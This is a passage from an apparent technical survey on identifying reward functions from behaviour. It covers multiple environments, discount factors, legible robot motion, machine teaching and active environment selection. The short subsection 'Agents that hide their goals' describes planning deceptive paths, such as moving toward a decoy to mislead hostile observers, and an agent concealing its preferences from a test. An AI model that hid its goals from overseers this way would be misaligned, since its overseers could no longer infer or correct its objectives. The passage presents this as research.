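Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the effects of an action change, the old data place no limit on its expected reward in the new environment. If the effects of every action change in every state, then for any policy, some reward fits the old data perfectly and makes that policy optimal in the new environment. Skalse and Abate conclude that a data source cannot guarantee a reward that transfers to such an environment if it cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by S′-redistribution. The result does not apply if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the current state.

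These calculations also assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. Even then, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that observing one expert in one environment is generally not enough to identify the reward, although observing experts who share a reward but face different environments can be enough. Watching the employee at the locked door would quickly distinguish the three rewards in the table.

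## Why does a second environment reveal what one cannot?

The locked kitchen door distinguishes the three rewards because trying the door and staying put lead to the same place. Any preference between the two actions must therefore come from their immediate rewards. With the door open, the preference also depends on the value of the room each action leads to.

One further number is enough to determine the whole reward. Let D be the value of being in the kitchen minus the value of being in the office while the door is open. The employee is entropy-regularised with β = 1 and stays in the kitchen 86% of the time, so the logarithm of the odds of staying is 1.8, and

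1.8 = R(kitchen, stay) − R(kitchen, leave) + 0.9D.

At the locked door, the log odds of staying equal the difference between the two rewards. If the employee tries the door half the time, as they would under the presence reward, that difference is 0, so D is 2. D would be 0 under the arrival reward and 12 under the exit reward. Once the observer knows D, they can compute all four rewards from the policy, up to a constant.

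### Subtracting one policy from the other

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose an observer knows the policies of two entropy-regularised agents who share a reward but live in different environments, or who discount the future differently. The formula that recovers a reward from a policy and a set of state values applies to both agents:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s, a, s′)V₁(s′)

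R(s, a) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s, a, s′)V₂(s′).

Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward:

V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s, a, s′)V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s, a, s′)V₂(s′) = (1/β) log(π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)).

The observer knows the right-hand side and every coefficient on the left. Only the state values are unknown, and the equations are linear in them. With n states and k actions there are nk equations and 2n unknowns, so a floor with 100 squares and five actions gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns. A solution for V₁ then gives the reward.

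A second environment cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward. Adding c raises all the values in the first environment by c/(1 − γ₁) and all those in the second by c/(1 − γ₂), but neither agent behaves differently. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies the same. For such a pair, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant.

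The second possibility lets the observer check the assumption that the reward is the same. The equations for the two rooms imply that the probabilities of trying a locked door from the kitchen and from the office add up to 1. No single reward fits an employee who tries it half the time from the kitchen and 80% of the time from the office. Either the employee's tastes have changed or the observer has the wrong model of how the employee chooses.

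A second discount factor can replace a second building. Suppose two employees have the same tastes, but one is less patient and so gives less weight to what follows each action. For every reward that fits the original policy, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the kitchen at discount factor γ is

1.8 − (0.9 − γ)D.

At γ = 0.9 the term in D vanishes, so the original policy gives no information about D. At γ = 0.5, an employee with the presence reward chooses the kitchen 73% of the time, while one with the exit reward chooses it only 5% of the time.

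Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant from each of six random starting points, with only small numerical errors. The observer must know both discount factors, which is easier in a simulation than with two real employees.

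### How different is different enough?

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues replace it with an equivalent test in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ, and put two blocks side by side:

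[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ   I − γ₂P₂ₐ ].

Stack these rows of blocks for all the actions. The result has one column for each unknown value, and its rank is the number of independent equations. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank = 2n − 1.

With three environments, a similar matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

In the two rooms, n is 2, so the rank has to be 3. Open doors and locked doors together reach 3. But a second environment can differ from the first and settle nothing. Suppose the door sticks, so that an attempt to change rooms succeeds only 9 times in 19 and otherwise leaves the employee in place. Suppose too that the employee has become more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. Changing rooms now takes about twice as long, but each step of delay costs half as much. For each action,

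I − 0.95P₂ₐ = ½(I − 0.9P₁ₐ),

so the second block repeats the first at half the size and the rank is only 2. All the values double, and the policy stays the same whatever the reward. Either change alone would have settled the matter.

The table gives the probability of choosing the kitchen in each case. For the locked door, choosing the kitchen means staying put when already there.

| Reward | D | Open door, γ = 0.9 | Open door, γ = 0.5 | Locked door, γ = 0.9 | Sticking door, γ = 0.95 |
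|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 2 | 86% | 73% | 50% | 86% |
| Arrival | 0 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Exit | 12 | 86% | 5% | 0.01% | 86% |

If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. The observer subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences, and the result must have rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition lets a single policy identify a reward that depends only on the state. In a deterministic building, the condition requires the chain of links between states described earlier. A building where the employee must change rooms at every step fails the test, even with two doors, because both doors lead to the same place and patience doesn't affect the choice. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are always enough in problems where the state responds linearly to the agent's actions,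 with Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

Exact cancellation seems to be rare when environments vary freely. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid also met the rank condition, though they differed only in the chance that a random move replaced the intended one (40% in one, 20% in the other).

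### What stays hidden in every environment

Behaviour cannot show how much an agent cares about features of the world outside its control. Suppose the weather changes independently of anything the employee does. Adding 5 to the reward for every rainy step would not change any of the employee's choices, in any building or climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environment contains a variable of this kind, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

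Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. The employee's taste for rain doesn't affect how they move between rooms, but it would matter if the employer offered them a choice between jobs in a wet city and a dry one.

The theorems also assume that an action in a given state keeps its reward when its effects change, as in the locked-door example. If the reward instead depends on the room where the employee ends up, no new layout can reveal potential shaping. This is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same, because rewards that differ only by shaping then predict the same behaviour in every layout. They may predict different behaviour if the agent becomes more or less patient.

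### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

An observer who cannot identify the reward may still be able to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalise* to a third if every reward that fits both observed policies produces optimal behaviour in the third. Adding the third environment to the equations introduces n new unknowns, its state values. The first two environments generalise to the third exactly when this addition raises the rank of the system by n. The new equations then only determine the new values, so watching the agent in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

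The open door and the sticking door together have a rank of 2. Adding the locked door raises the rank to 5, an increase of 3, but the condition allows an increase of only 2. Someone who had watched the employee with the first two doors therefore could not predict what would happen at the third. The condition is also necessary, because when it fails, some reward fits everything the observer has seen but leads to suboptimal behaviour in the new environment.

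Rolland and colleagues tested transfer on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one extra square in a random direction. The agent can't control the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. Yet a reward learned from experts under four different wind patterns gave the optimal policy under a new pattern, and observing further experts added nothing. The researchers suspect that the number of experts needed is related to the number of directions the wind can blow.

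In another test, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of 552, well below the 799 needed for identification, but the reward recovered from them still generalised to a third environment where productivity fluctuated far more. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments determined the weights exactly, with no free constant.

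A reward learned from two discount factors in one environment can also generalise to every other discount factor. This holds if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent can take that action and any other in either order with the same result. In an open grid, going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up, except at the edges. Rolland and colleagues found that transfer worked in their grid despite the edges. They also note that earlier work by Metelli and others on transferable rewards needed stronger assumptions about the new environment.

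### A deadline as a second environment

A known deadline can replace a second environment, because the agent's policy changes as the end approaches. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, turn this into a fast computational test. They write down the policy equation for every time step and treat the rewards and all the state values as unknown. They then compute every change to the reward that some change in the values can offset, leaving the policy the same. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these changes form a one-dimensional space, which contains only the constants.

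The time needed to check this condition grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The corresponding condition of Cao and colleagues involves every possible sequence of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Shehab and colleagues also give tests for the weaker question of whether the policy determines the total rewards of whole trajectories. These tests examine them one at a time, which saves memory but can still be slow.

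The main test was applied to a grid of 25 squares, with tasks of 15 steps and actions that succeeded 90% of the time. An open grid passed, but it failed once the agent could no longer stay in the same square. Two altered grids also failed. In one, the agent started in a strip of squares that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, a wall forced the agent to go straight up the left-hand column. The undetermined rewards were those of the squares in the strip in the first grid and in the column in the second.

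The researchers also used prior knowledge, assuming that the reward in the walled grid depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. With this assumption, the reward was identifiable at least up to a constant in all four arrangements of the landmarks that they show, and exactly in three of them. Someone who wants to know how much people value the two landmarks could run the test before collecting any data.

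### Learning from corrections

The results so far rely on the agent's mistakes. An optimal agent's behavior gives the observer only inequalities about the reward, so two environments are rarely enough. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze who always takes a shortest route to a square x, and passes through another square y whenever a shortest route allows it. The agent may value only x, or may also value y a little. Moving the walls can reveal which. In one maze, the agent goes to y, which is at most four steps away, instead of x, which is at least 11 steps away. This shows that y has some value and limits how much more x can be worth.

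Each new maze narrows the range in this way, but no maze reveals the reward's units or zero point. Amin and Singh prove that, for rewards that depend only on the state, these are the only differences that no environment can reveal. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) fix the units by adding a known reward for each task to the person's own unknown reward. A driver's own reward might include courtesy to pedestrians, while the task reward is for parking the car. Two unknown rewards then lead to the same optimal behavior in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

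To prove this, suppose two candidates θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and let the task reward be −θ′. A person with reward θ′ then has a total reward of zero everywhere and is indifferent between all actions. A person with reward θ has a total reward of θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. If this person starts in i and can either stay there for ever or move to j for ever, only moving is optimal, whereas under θ′ staying is just as good.

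A learner that can design the tasks needs very few of them. Suppose each room's reward lies between −1 and 1, measured relative to a reference room worth 0. In each task, a person in any other room can either stay there forever or move to the reference room forever, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty to staying. The person's choice shows whether the room's own reward is above or below the break-even value, at which the two options would be equally good. The learner sets the bonus or penalty so that this value is the middle of the remaining range, which halves the range with each task. Seven tasks are enough to find the reward to within 0.01. This number doesn't depend on how many rooms there are, because a single task can test them all.

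Amin and Singh earlier did something similar without task rewards. Their method first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, then compares each remaining state with a gamble between the best and the worst. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. They also tested a more realistic case where the experimenter can only move walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best method using one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. With 25 randomly generated mazes, the largest error averaged about 1, and algorithms that choose each maze based on earlier results reduced it further.

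In the repeated setting, the learner does not choose the tasks. It faces one after another, in any order, and proposes a policy for each. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person counts this as a mistake and demonstrates what to do. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that limits the total number of mistakes:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every reward still considered possible. Here d is the number of states minus one, because the reference state is fixed at 0.
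2. In each task, act as if the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid were the true one.
3. After a mistake, discard every reward in the ellipsoid that favours the learner's policy over the demonstrated one by more than the centre does. This cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and keeps the half that contains the true reward.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around that half and continue.

Every mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and the cuts never remove rewards very close to the true one. The volume therefore cannot shrink indefinitely, and the number of mistakes is at most

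2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

For ε = 0.1, this gives a limit of 14 mistakes with two states and about 860 with ten. In the worst case, any algorithm must make at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). To show this, Amin and colleagues imagine an opponent who asks about one state at a time and always sets the task reward so that the learner has to guess. Because of the gap between d² and d, a better algorithm may exist.

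A learner who has stopped making mistakes may still not know the reward. If the task never changes, the learner can avoid mistakes by copying the first demonstration, without learning anything more about the reward. The estimated reward is sure to be within ε of the true reward only when no possible task could lead to another mistake.

### The price of finite data

Real observers have to estimate policies from a limited number of choices, so two environments that differ enough in theory may be too similar in practice. Suppose the employee has the presence reward and the observer sees 1,000 choices at each of two discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate of D has a standard error of about 0.3, small enough to separate the three rewards in the table easily. With 0.9 and 0.89, the rank is still 3, but the standard error is about 13 and the estimate is useless.

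Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank misleading. An observer who put the chance of getting through the sticking door at 47%, instead of 9 in 19, would calculate a rank of 3 and wrongly conclude that the reward was identifiable. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to having a rank below 2n − 1. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the conclusion is safe when this value exceeds

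ε√(2k) × the larger discount factor.

For the sticking door, the value is about 0.0003, below the threshold of about 0.014, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. For the locked door, the value is about 0.09, which is large enough to allow errors of up to 0.05. Halving the error in the estimated transitions takes roughly four times as many observations.

Amin and colleagues extend their mistake bound to the case where a person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies. The person starts from the state where the learner went wrong, since a demonstration from the beginning might never reach it. One trajectory is a noisy sample of the person's policy, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before it cuts the ellipsoid. This multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², so a standard ten times stricter can mean about a hundred times as many mistakes.

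Earlier guarantees for passive observation in one environment limited the error in reproducing the expert's behaviour from a learned reward. That limit shrank only with the square root of the number of recordings, so reducing it to a tenth took a hundred times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that ten times as many are enough for entropy-regularised agents when the candidate rewards are weighted sums of known features. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to whole trajectories. If none of the candidates is exactly right, their guarantee still holds for the gap to the best candidate.

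Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the squared error in the estimated weights, and this bound shrinks at the same rate. No method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors when the environment is deterministic and the true reward is among the candidates. Their earlier guarantee for recovering the weights required the data to cover all the states, but the new one does not. Even so, D cannot be determined from any number of recordings made while the kitchen door is open.

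## Can the observer or the agent choose more revealing trajectories?

Some trajectories reveal far more about the reward function than others. An agent that wants others to understand it can take a route that reveals its goal early, and an observer can choose the setting in which the agent acts.

### Legible motion

A robot arm is reaching for one of two neighbouring objects on a table, and a person is waiting to pick up the other. If the arm moves straight to its target, the person may have to wait until late in the movement to see which one it is. If the arm curves away from the other object at the start, the person can tell much sooner.

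Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the straight movement predictable and the curved one legible. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, so it maximises the probability of the path given the goal. Legible motion helps an observer who does not know the goal infer it, so it maximises the probability of the goal given the path. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

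The *legibility* score of a trajectory is a weighted average of the probability that an observer gives to the true goal G as the movement unfolds:

legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt,

where T is the total time. The weight T − t is largest at the start, so a path scores well if it makes the true goal probable early.

In the airport room with a gate in each far corner, a passenger heading for the right-hand gate can take the two sideways steps last or first. The table shows the probability of the right-hand gate after each step, calculated with the excess-cost likelihood, β = 1 and weights that fall from 6 to 1.

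| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 and 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward four times, then right twice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 0.56 |
| Right twice, then forward four times | 88% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.95 |

The more legible route diverges at the first step instead of the fifth, and it is no longer than the other route. By taking it, the passenger voluntarily does what the barrier at the entrance would force everyone to do.

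A robot arm usually has to take a longer path to be more legible, because only one path is shortest. Suppose the arm is reaching for the right-hand of two objects 20 cm apart, and its hand starts 60 cm in front of the midpoint between them. The straight path to the right-hand object is 60.8 cm long. If β is 0.3 per centimetre, an observer gives that object a probability of 72% when the hand is halfway there. If the hand instead heads for a point 30 cm forward and 15 cm to the right before turning towards the object, the probability at that point is 93%. This path is 64.0 cm long, 5% longer than the straight one.

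### How far to exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa generate a legible path by starting with the predictable one and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that raises its legibility score fastest. With two objects, every adjustment moves the path further from the wrong object. Under their cost function, which is based on squared speed, the score keeps rising however far the path strays. A real observer would eventually wonder whether the robot was broken, so Dragan and Srinivasa cap the path's cost.

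An experiment to find the best cap used slow 28-second videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Participants stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal, and scored more for a correct answer the earlier they gave it. The experiment compared the predictable path with six legible ones, whose cost caps doubled from 10 to 320, and collected one usable response from each of 297 people. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The average score peaked at a cap of 40 and did not fall significantly at higher caps.

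However, people who saw the most exaggerated path tended to answer either immediately or at the very end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often correct with a cap of 40 than with either the predictable path or a cap of 320. With the cap at 320, they were significantly more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The legibility score cannot account for this reaction because it assumes that one of the listed goals is correct.

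The layout also limits legibility. If three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a curve to either side would suggest the object on that side. In the narrow corridor with the library and the canteen, no movement before the fork can favour either goal under this score.

### Legibility in shared tasks

In these studies people only watched, but in recent experiments they have also acted. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied robots that help a person move an arm with a joystick. The robot infers which object the person wants and helps to reach it, but the person cannot tell what it has inferred. The researchers made the robot choose movements that balance progress towards the inferred object against the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the movement's probability for someone who wanted that object, divided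 by its probability for someone who wanted the most easily confused alternative.

In a simulation with two closely spaced objects, each trial paused halfway and the 20 participants said which object they thought the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, little better than guessing. Moderate legibility raised this to 96%, and high legibility to 99%, but some participants found the highly legible robot too assertive.

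Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the average task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion might expose the error sooner, but a confident robot also takes more control, which could make the error harder to correct.

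A movement should reveal what the observer needs to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people repeatedly pass a robot in a hallway two metres wide. When the robot signalled its destination, people rated its competence at 4.6 on a nine-point scale, the lowest of five methods. A robot with no legibility score received 5.1, although the difference was not significant. The two highest-rated methods, at about 5.7, signalled the side on which the robot would pass and adapted this to the person's movements. A pedestrian in a hallway already knows which end the robot is heading for, and moving straight towards that end does not show how it will pass. In a second study, legible motion also helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently improve.

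Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend legibility from movements to sequences of discrete actions, and find that the possible improvement in legibility varies greatly between tasks. They stress that the agent must score its plan using the observer's model of the task, not its own. For example, an observer who does not know that a door is locked may mistake the agent's detour for a sign of a different goal. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, train a generative model that can produce motion anywhere between highly ambiguous and highly legible. They tested it only in simulation, without human observers.

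### Showing and doing

A person demonstrating a task can also choose more revealing trajectories. Someone who is only doing the task tends to choose trajectories with a high reward. A teacher also considers what a learner would infer from each trajectory, and favours those that would make the learner most confident in the true reward. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a Bayesian model of such teaching. In two experiments, people who were teaching a task changed their behaviour as the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned more from these demonstrations than from people simply doing the task, even though the algorithms did not account for the teaching.

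An observer who does know this can learn still more. Suppose the airport room also has a shop in the middle of the far wall, and the three destinations are equally likely. Passengers who are just walking choose at random among the shortest routes. A passenger going to the shop always steps forward first, and one going to a gate does so two times in three. After a first step forward, the probability of the shop is therefore

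1 / (1 + ⅔ + ⅔) = 43%.

Now suppose that the passenger is demonstrating the route and would always turn first when heading for a gate. An observer who knows this can be certain from the same step forward that the passenger is heading for the shop. An observer who wrongly assumes that an ordinary passenger is demonstrating will be just as certain, although there is a 57% chance that the passenger is heading for a gate. Ho, Cushman and colleagues say that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. With this understanding, a pause or an exaggerated movement can carry a meaning it would not otherwise have.

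### The fewest demonstrations

A teacher who knows the true reward can also calculate which demonstrations to give. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Brown and Niekum, offers an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. When an optimal agent chooses a over b, the weights must satisfy

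w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

This inequality rules out half of all possible weights, leaving a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The weights that satisfy the inequalities for every choice the policy makes form its *behavioural equivalence class*. No demonstration of the policy in this environment can narrow the weights down further.

Suppose a courier dislikes both walking and noise. Each step reduces the courier's reward by d, and each noisy square reduces it by an additional n. The true values are d = 1 and n = 3. At four places in a building, the courier can either cross one noisy square or take a quiet detour.

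| Place | Extra steps in the detour | Courier's choice | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Detour | n ≥ d |
| 2 | 2 | Detour | n ≥ 2d |
| 3 | 4 | Noisy square | n ≤ 4d |
| 4 | 6 | Noisy square | n ≤ 6d |

The choices at places 2 and 3 together show that n is between two and four times d. This implies that d cannot be negative, so the inequalities from places 1 and 4 are redundant.

The courier can enter from the east and pass places 1 and 2, from the north and pass 1 and 4, or from the west and pass 3 and 4. The teacher needs one demonstration from the east and one from the west. A hundred demonstrations from the north would be less useful, because they would leave n anywhere between one and six times d.

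In larger problems, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the half-space for every choice the optimal policy makes.
2. Use linear programming to remove the redundant ones.
3. For each possible demonstration, list the remaining half-spaces that it would establish.
4. Add the demonstration that establishes the most new half-spaces, and repeat until none are missing.

The last two steps treat teaching as a set cover problem, which means covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Repeatedly adding the set that covers the most remaining items is fast, but it may use more sets than necessary. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) considers a learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward. Finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard even for this learner, so no efficient method is known for every case. The paper gives an efficient approximation whose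 guarantee weakens only logarithmically as the number of actions grows.

Even the best teacher cannot show whether the courier's n is 2.1 or 3.9 times d, because both values lead to the same choices throughout the building. Observing the courier's choice in a new corridor where the detour takes three extra steps would halve the range of possible values.

### Choosing the environment

The two-environment theorem shows that observing an agent in a second environment can resolve such ambiguities, but not which environment the observer should choose. In 2024, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed a method for designing each new environment using what the observer has learned so far. The observer searches for an environment where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst, then requests a demonstration there.

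For the employee who moves between the office and the kitchen, this rule would favour the locked door. Choosing the wrong one of the presence, arrival and exit rewards does no harm while the door is open, but their predictions differ widely when it is locked, so a wrong choice could then do serious harm.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report that this method learned more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than using random environments did, but had no theoretical guarantees. Their paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents a method with guarantees. The observer has a fixed set of environments that all share the expert's reward. A robotics laboratory, for example, might vary an object's weight or a surface's friction. In each round, the observer picks one environment and records one or more demonstrations there. The aim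 is to learn a reward that works well even in the environment where it does worst.

### Information as curvature

To choose an environment, the observer needs to know how much a demonstration there would reveal. Villin and colleagues measure this by the curvature of the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected total reward the expert can achieve for each set of reward weights. Because the expert is entropy-regularised, this total includes the bonus for unpredictable choices.

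A single choice shows why curvature measures information. Suppose the colleague at the drinks machine now chooses only between tea and coffee, with tea worth x and coffee worth 0. With β = 1, the optimal value is

V(x) = log(eˣ + 1).

The slope of this function is p, the probability of choosing tea. Its curvature is p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with x. If the colleague chooses each drink half the time, the curvature is 0.25, and we can estimate x from a hundred choices with a standard error of 0.2. If the colleague chooses tea 99% of the time, the curvature is about 0.01 and the standard error is about 1. Nearly certain choices therefore show us which drink the colleague prefers, but we learn little from them about how strong the preference is.

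Now suppose both drinks become more valuable by the same amount. The optimal value rises by exactly that amount, in a straight line, so the curvature in this direction is zero. The colleague's choices do not change either, so no number of cups could reveal the increase. In longer tasks, potential shaping and changes to the rewards of unreachable states create other directions of zero curvature. With several features, curvature is a matrix that gives the information in every direction:

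H(θ) = ∇²V(θ),

where θ is the list of reward weights. Because a direction that is flat in one environment may be curved in another, the observer adds up the matrices of all the environments visited so far.

The sum determines an ellipsoid of plausible weights, which is narrow in directions where the observer has much information and wide where the observer has little. The most useful environment adds a lot of information in a wide direction. For each candidate environment, the method finds the direction with the largest ratio of new information to information already gathered, then chooses the candidate with the highest ratio.

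Suppose 99 of 100 buildings reveal only how much a courier dislikes noise, all equally well, and the last reveals only how much the courier dislikes walking. After one visit to each, another visit to one of the 99 would increase what the observer knows about noise by 1/99, while another visit to the last building would double what the observer knows about walking. The rule therefore keeps selecting the last building until it has had as many visits as the other 99 combined. Visiting the buildings in turn would give it only 1% of the visits.

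### Warm-up and active phases

The curvature depends on the true reward, which the observer does not know, so the method begins with a warm-up phase. This phase visits all the environments in turn until the estimated reward is close enough to the true reward to give reliable curvatures. In the active phase, the method updates the estimate after each round and uses it to choose the next environment.

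Villin and colleagues prove a bound on how much the expert would lose, in the worst environment of the set, by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. For deterministic environments the bound is proportional to

d² / (nm),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds, m is the number of demonstrations in each, and d is the number of independent directions that the environments can reveal between them. The bound applies if the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m is not too large. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it. The error in the weights shrinks only with the square root of n, but the loss grows with the square of a small error, because a slight departure from the best policy costs very little.

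The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but does not appear in the bound. If the observer took the environments in turn instead of choosing among them, the number of environments would replace one factor of d in the bound. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee when there are more environments than d, the number of directions to learn about.

The researchers tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. The observer saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then used the learned reward in 1,000 new ones. In one kind of set, all ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were close to each other and some were isolated. The table gives the loss in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100.

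| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |

When the environments differed evenly, most of the benefit came simply from using several of them, and careful selection added little. Selection mattered more when the environments differed unevenly. When all ten environments were equivalent, all methods performed about equally well.

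A second test used 100 mazes of 49 squares, each with the same three goals but different walls. Active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, which is the source of the headline figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The version with a warm-up matched active choice from the start only after about 60 demonstrations. The theorem covers only this slower version, so there is no proof yet for the reduction seen in the mazes. The researchers suggest that their warm-up is longer than necessary.

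The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If the rest of the maze is open, an expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally valuable. In a solvable maze, the observer would have to separate the values of these squares from the goals' effect on the expert's path.

### Agents that hide their goals

Legibility and teaching both depend on a cooperative agent. An agent can also use the legibility score to mislead, as Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) show in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*. Their program plans paths that reveal the goal to friendly observers and hide it from hostile ones. Observers may see different parts of the route, so the program can avoid the areas that hostile observers see. It can also move as legibly as possible towards a decoy. In the airport, a passenger heading for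 the right-hand gate can take the first step to the left. This adds only two steps, but an observer who trusts the excess-cost likelihood will give the left-hand gate a probability of 88%.

When the observer chooses the environment, the expert does not have to help but must not act strategically. An employee who wants to conceal a dislike of the kitchen could leave the locked door alone, and the observer would draw the wrong conclusion even from a well-chosen test.

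The observer also needs to know how reliably the agent pursues its reward. Brown and Niekum derive their half-spaces by assuming that the agent never makes a mistake, while Villin and colleagues assume that β is known. If the agent does not behave as Villin and colleagues' model predicts, their bound gains a term proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour.

People's feedback may also depend on more than the task. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that was set to place either 25% or 75% of its pieces correctly. They were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the less competent robot and to make unnecessary corrections to the more competent one. A learner that treats every uncorrected movement as approved would therefore misinterpret their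 feedback.

Finally, the observer can choose only among the available environments. If a new environment depends on a direction of the reward that none of these reveals, Villin and colleagues' bound includes an error that no number of demonstrations can remove. A robotics laboratory can often add another environment, but an economist studying how workers choose jobs usually has to wait for the labour market to change.

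## Do more trajectories help when the agent errs or is misinformed?

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how systematic errors can mislead an observer, using the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who explains behaviour as sensible choice plus random error will conclude that this person wants to smoke, and every further cigarette will strengthen that conclusion.

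An agent's *planner* is the rule that turns its reward function into a policy. It includes the agent's biases, habits and false beliefs. Most of the results so far treat the planner as known, and even then several reward functions may fit the observed behaviour. When the planner is also unknown, two explanations can differ in what the agent wants and how it pursues it, yet predict the same behaviour.

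### Temptation, error or taste

Alice sets out for lunch along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but turns off before reaching it and eats at a donut store. She should have kept walking if she wanted the café, and if she wanted donuts, she should have gone to another branch of the same chain that was closer to where she started.

Evans and colleagues explain this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly delay reduces the reward's value. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because each day of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ.

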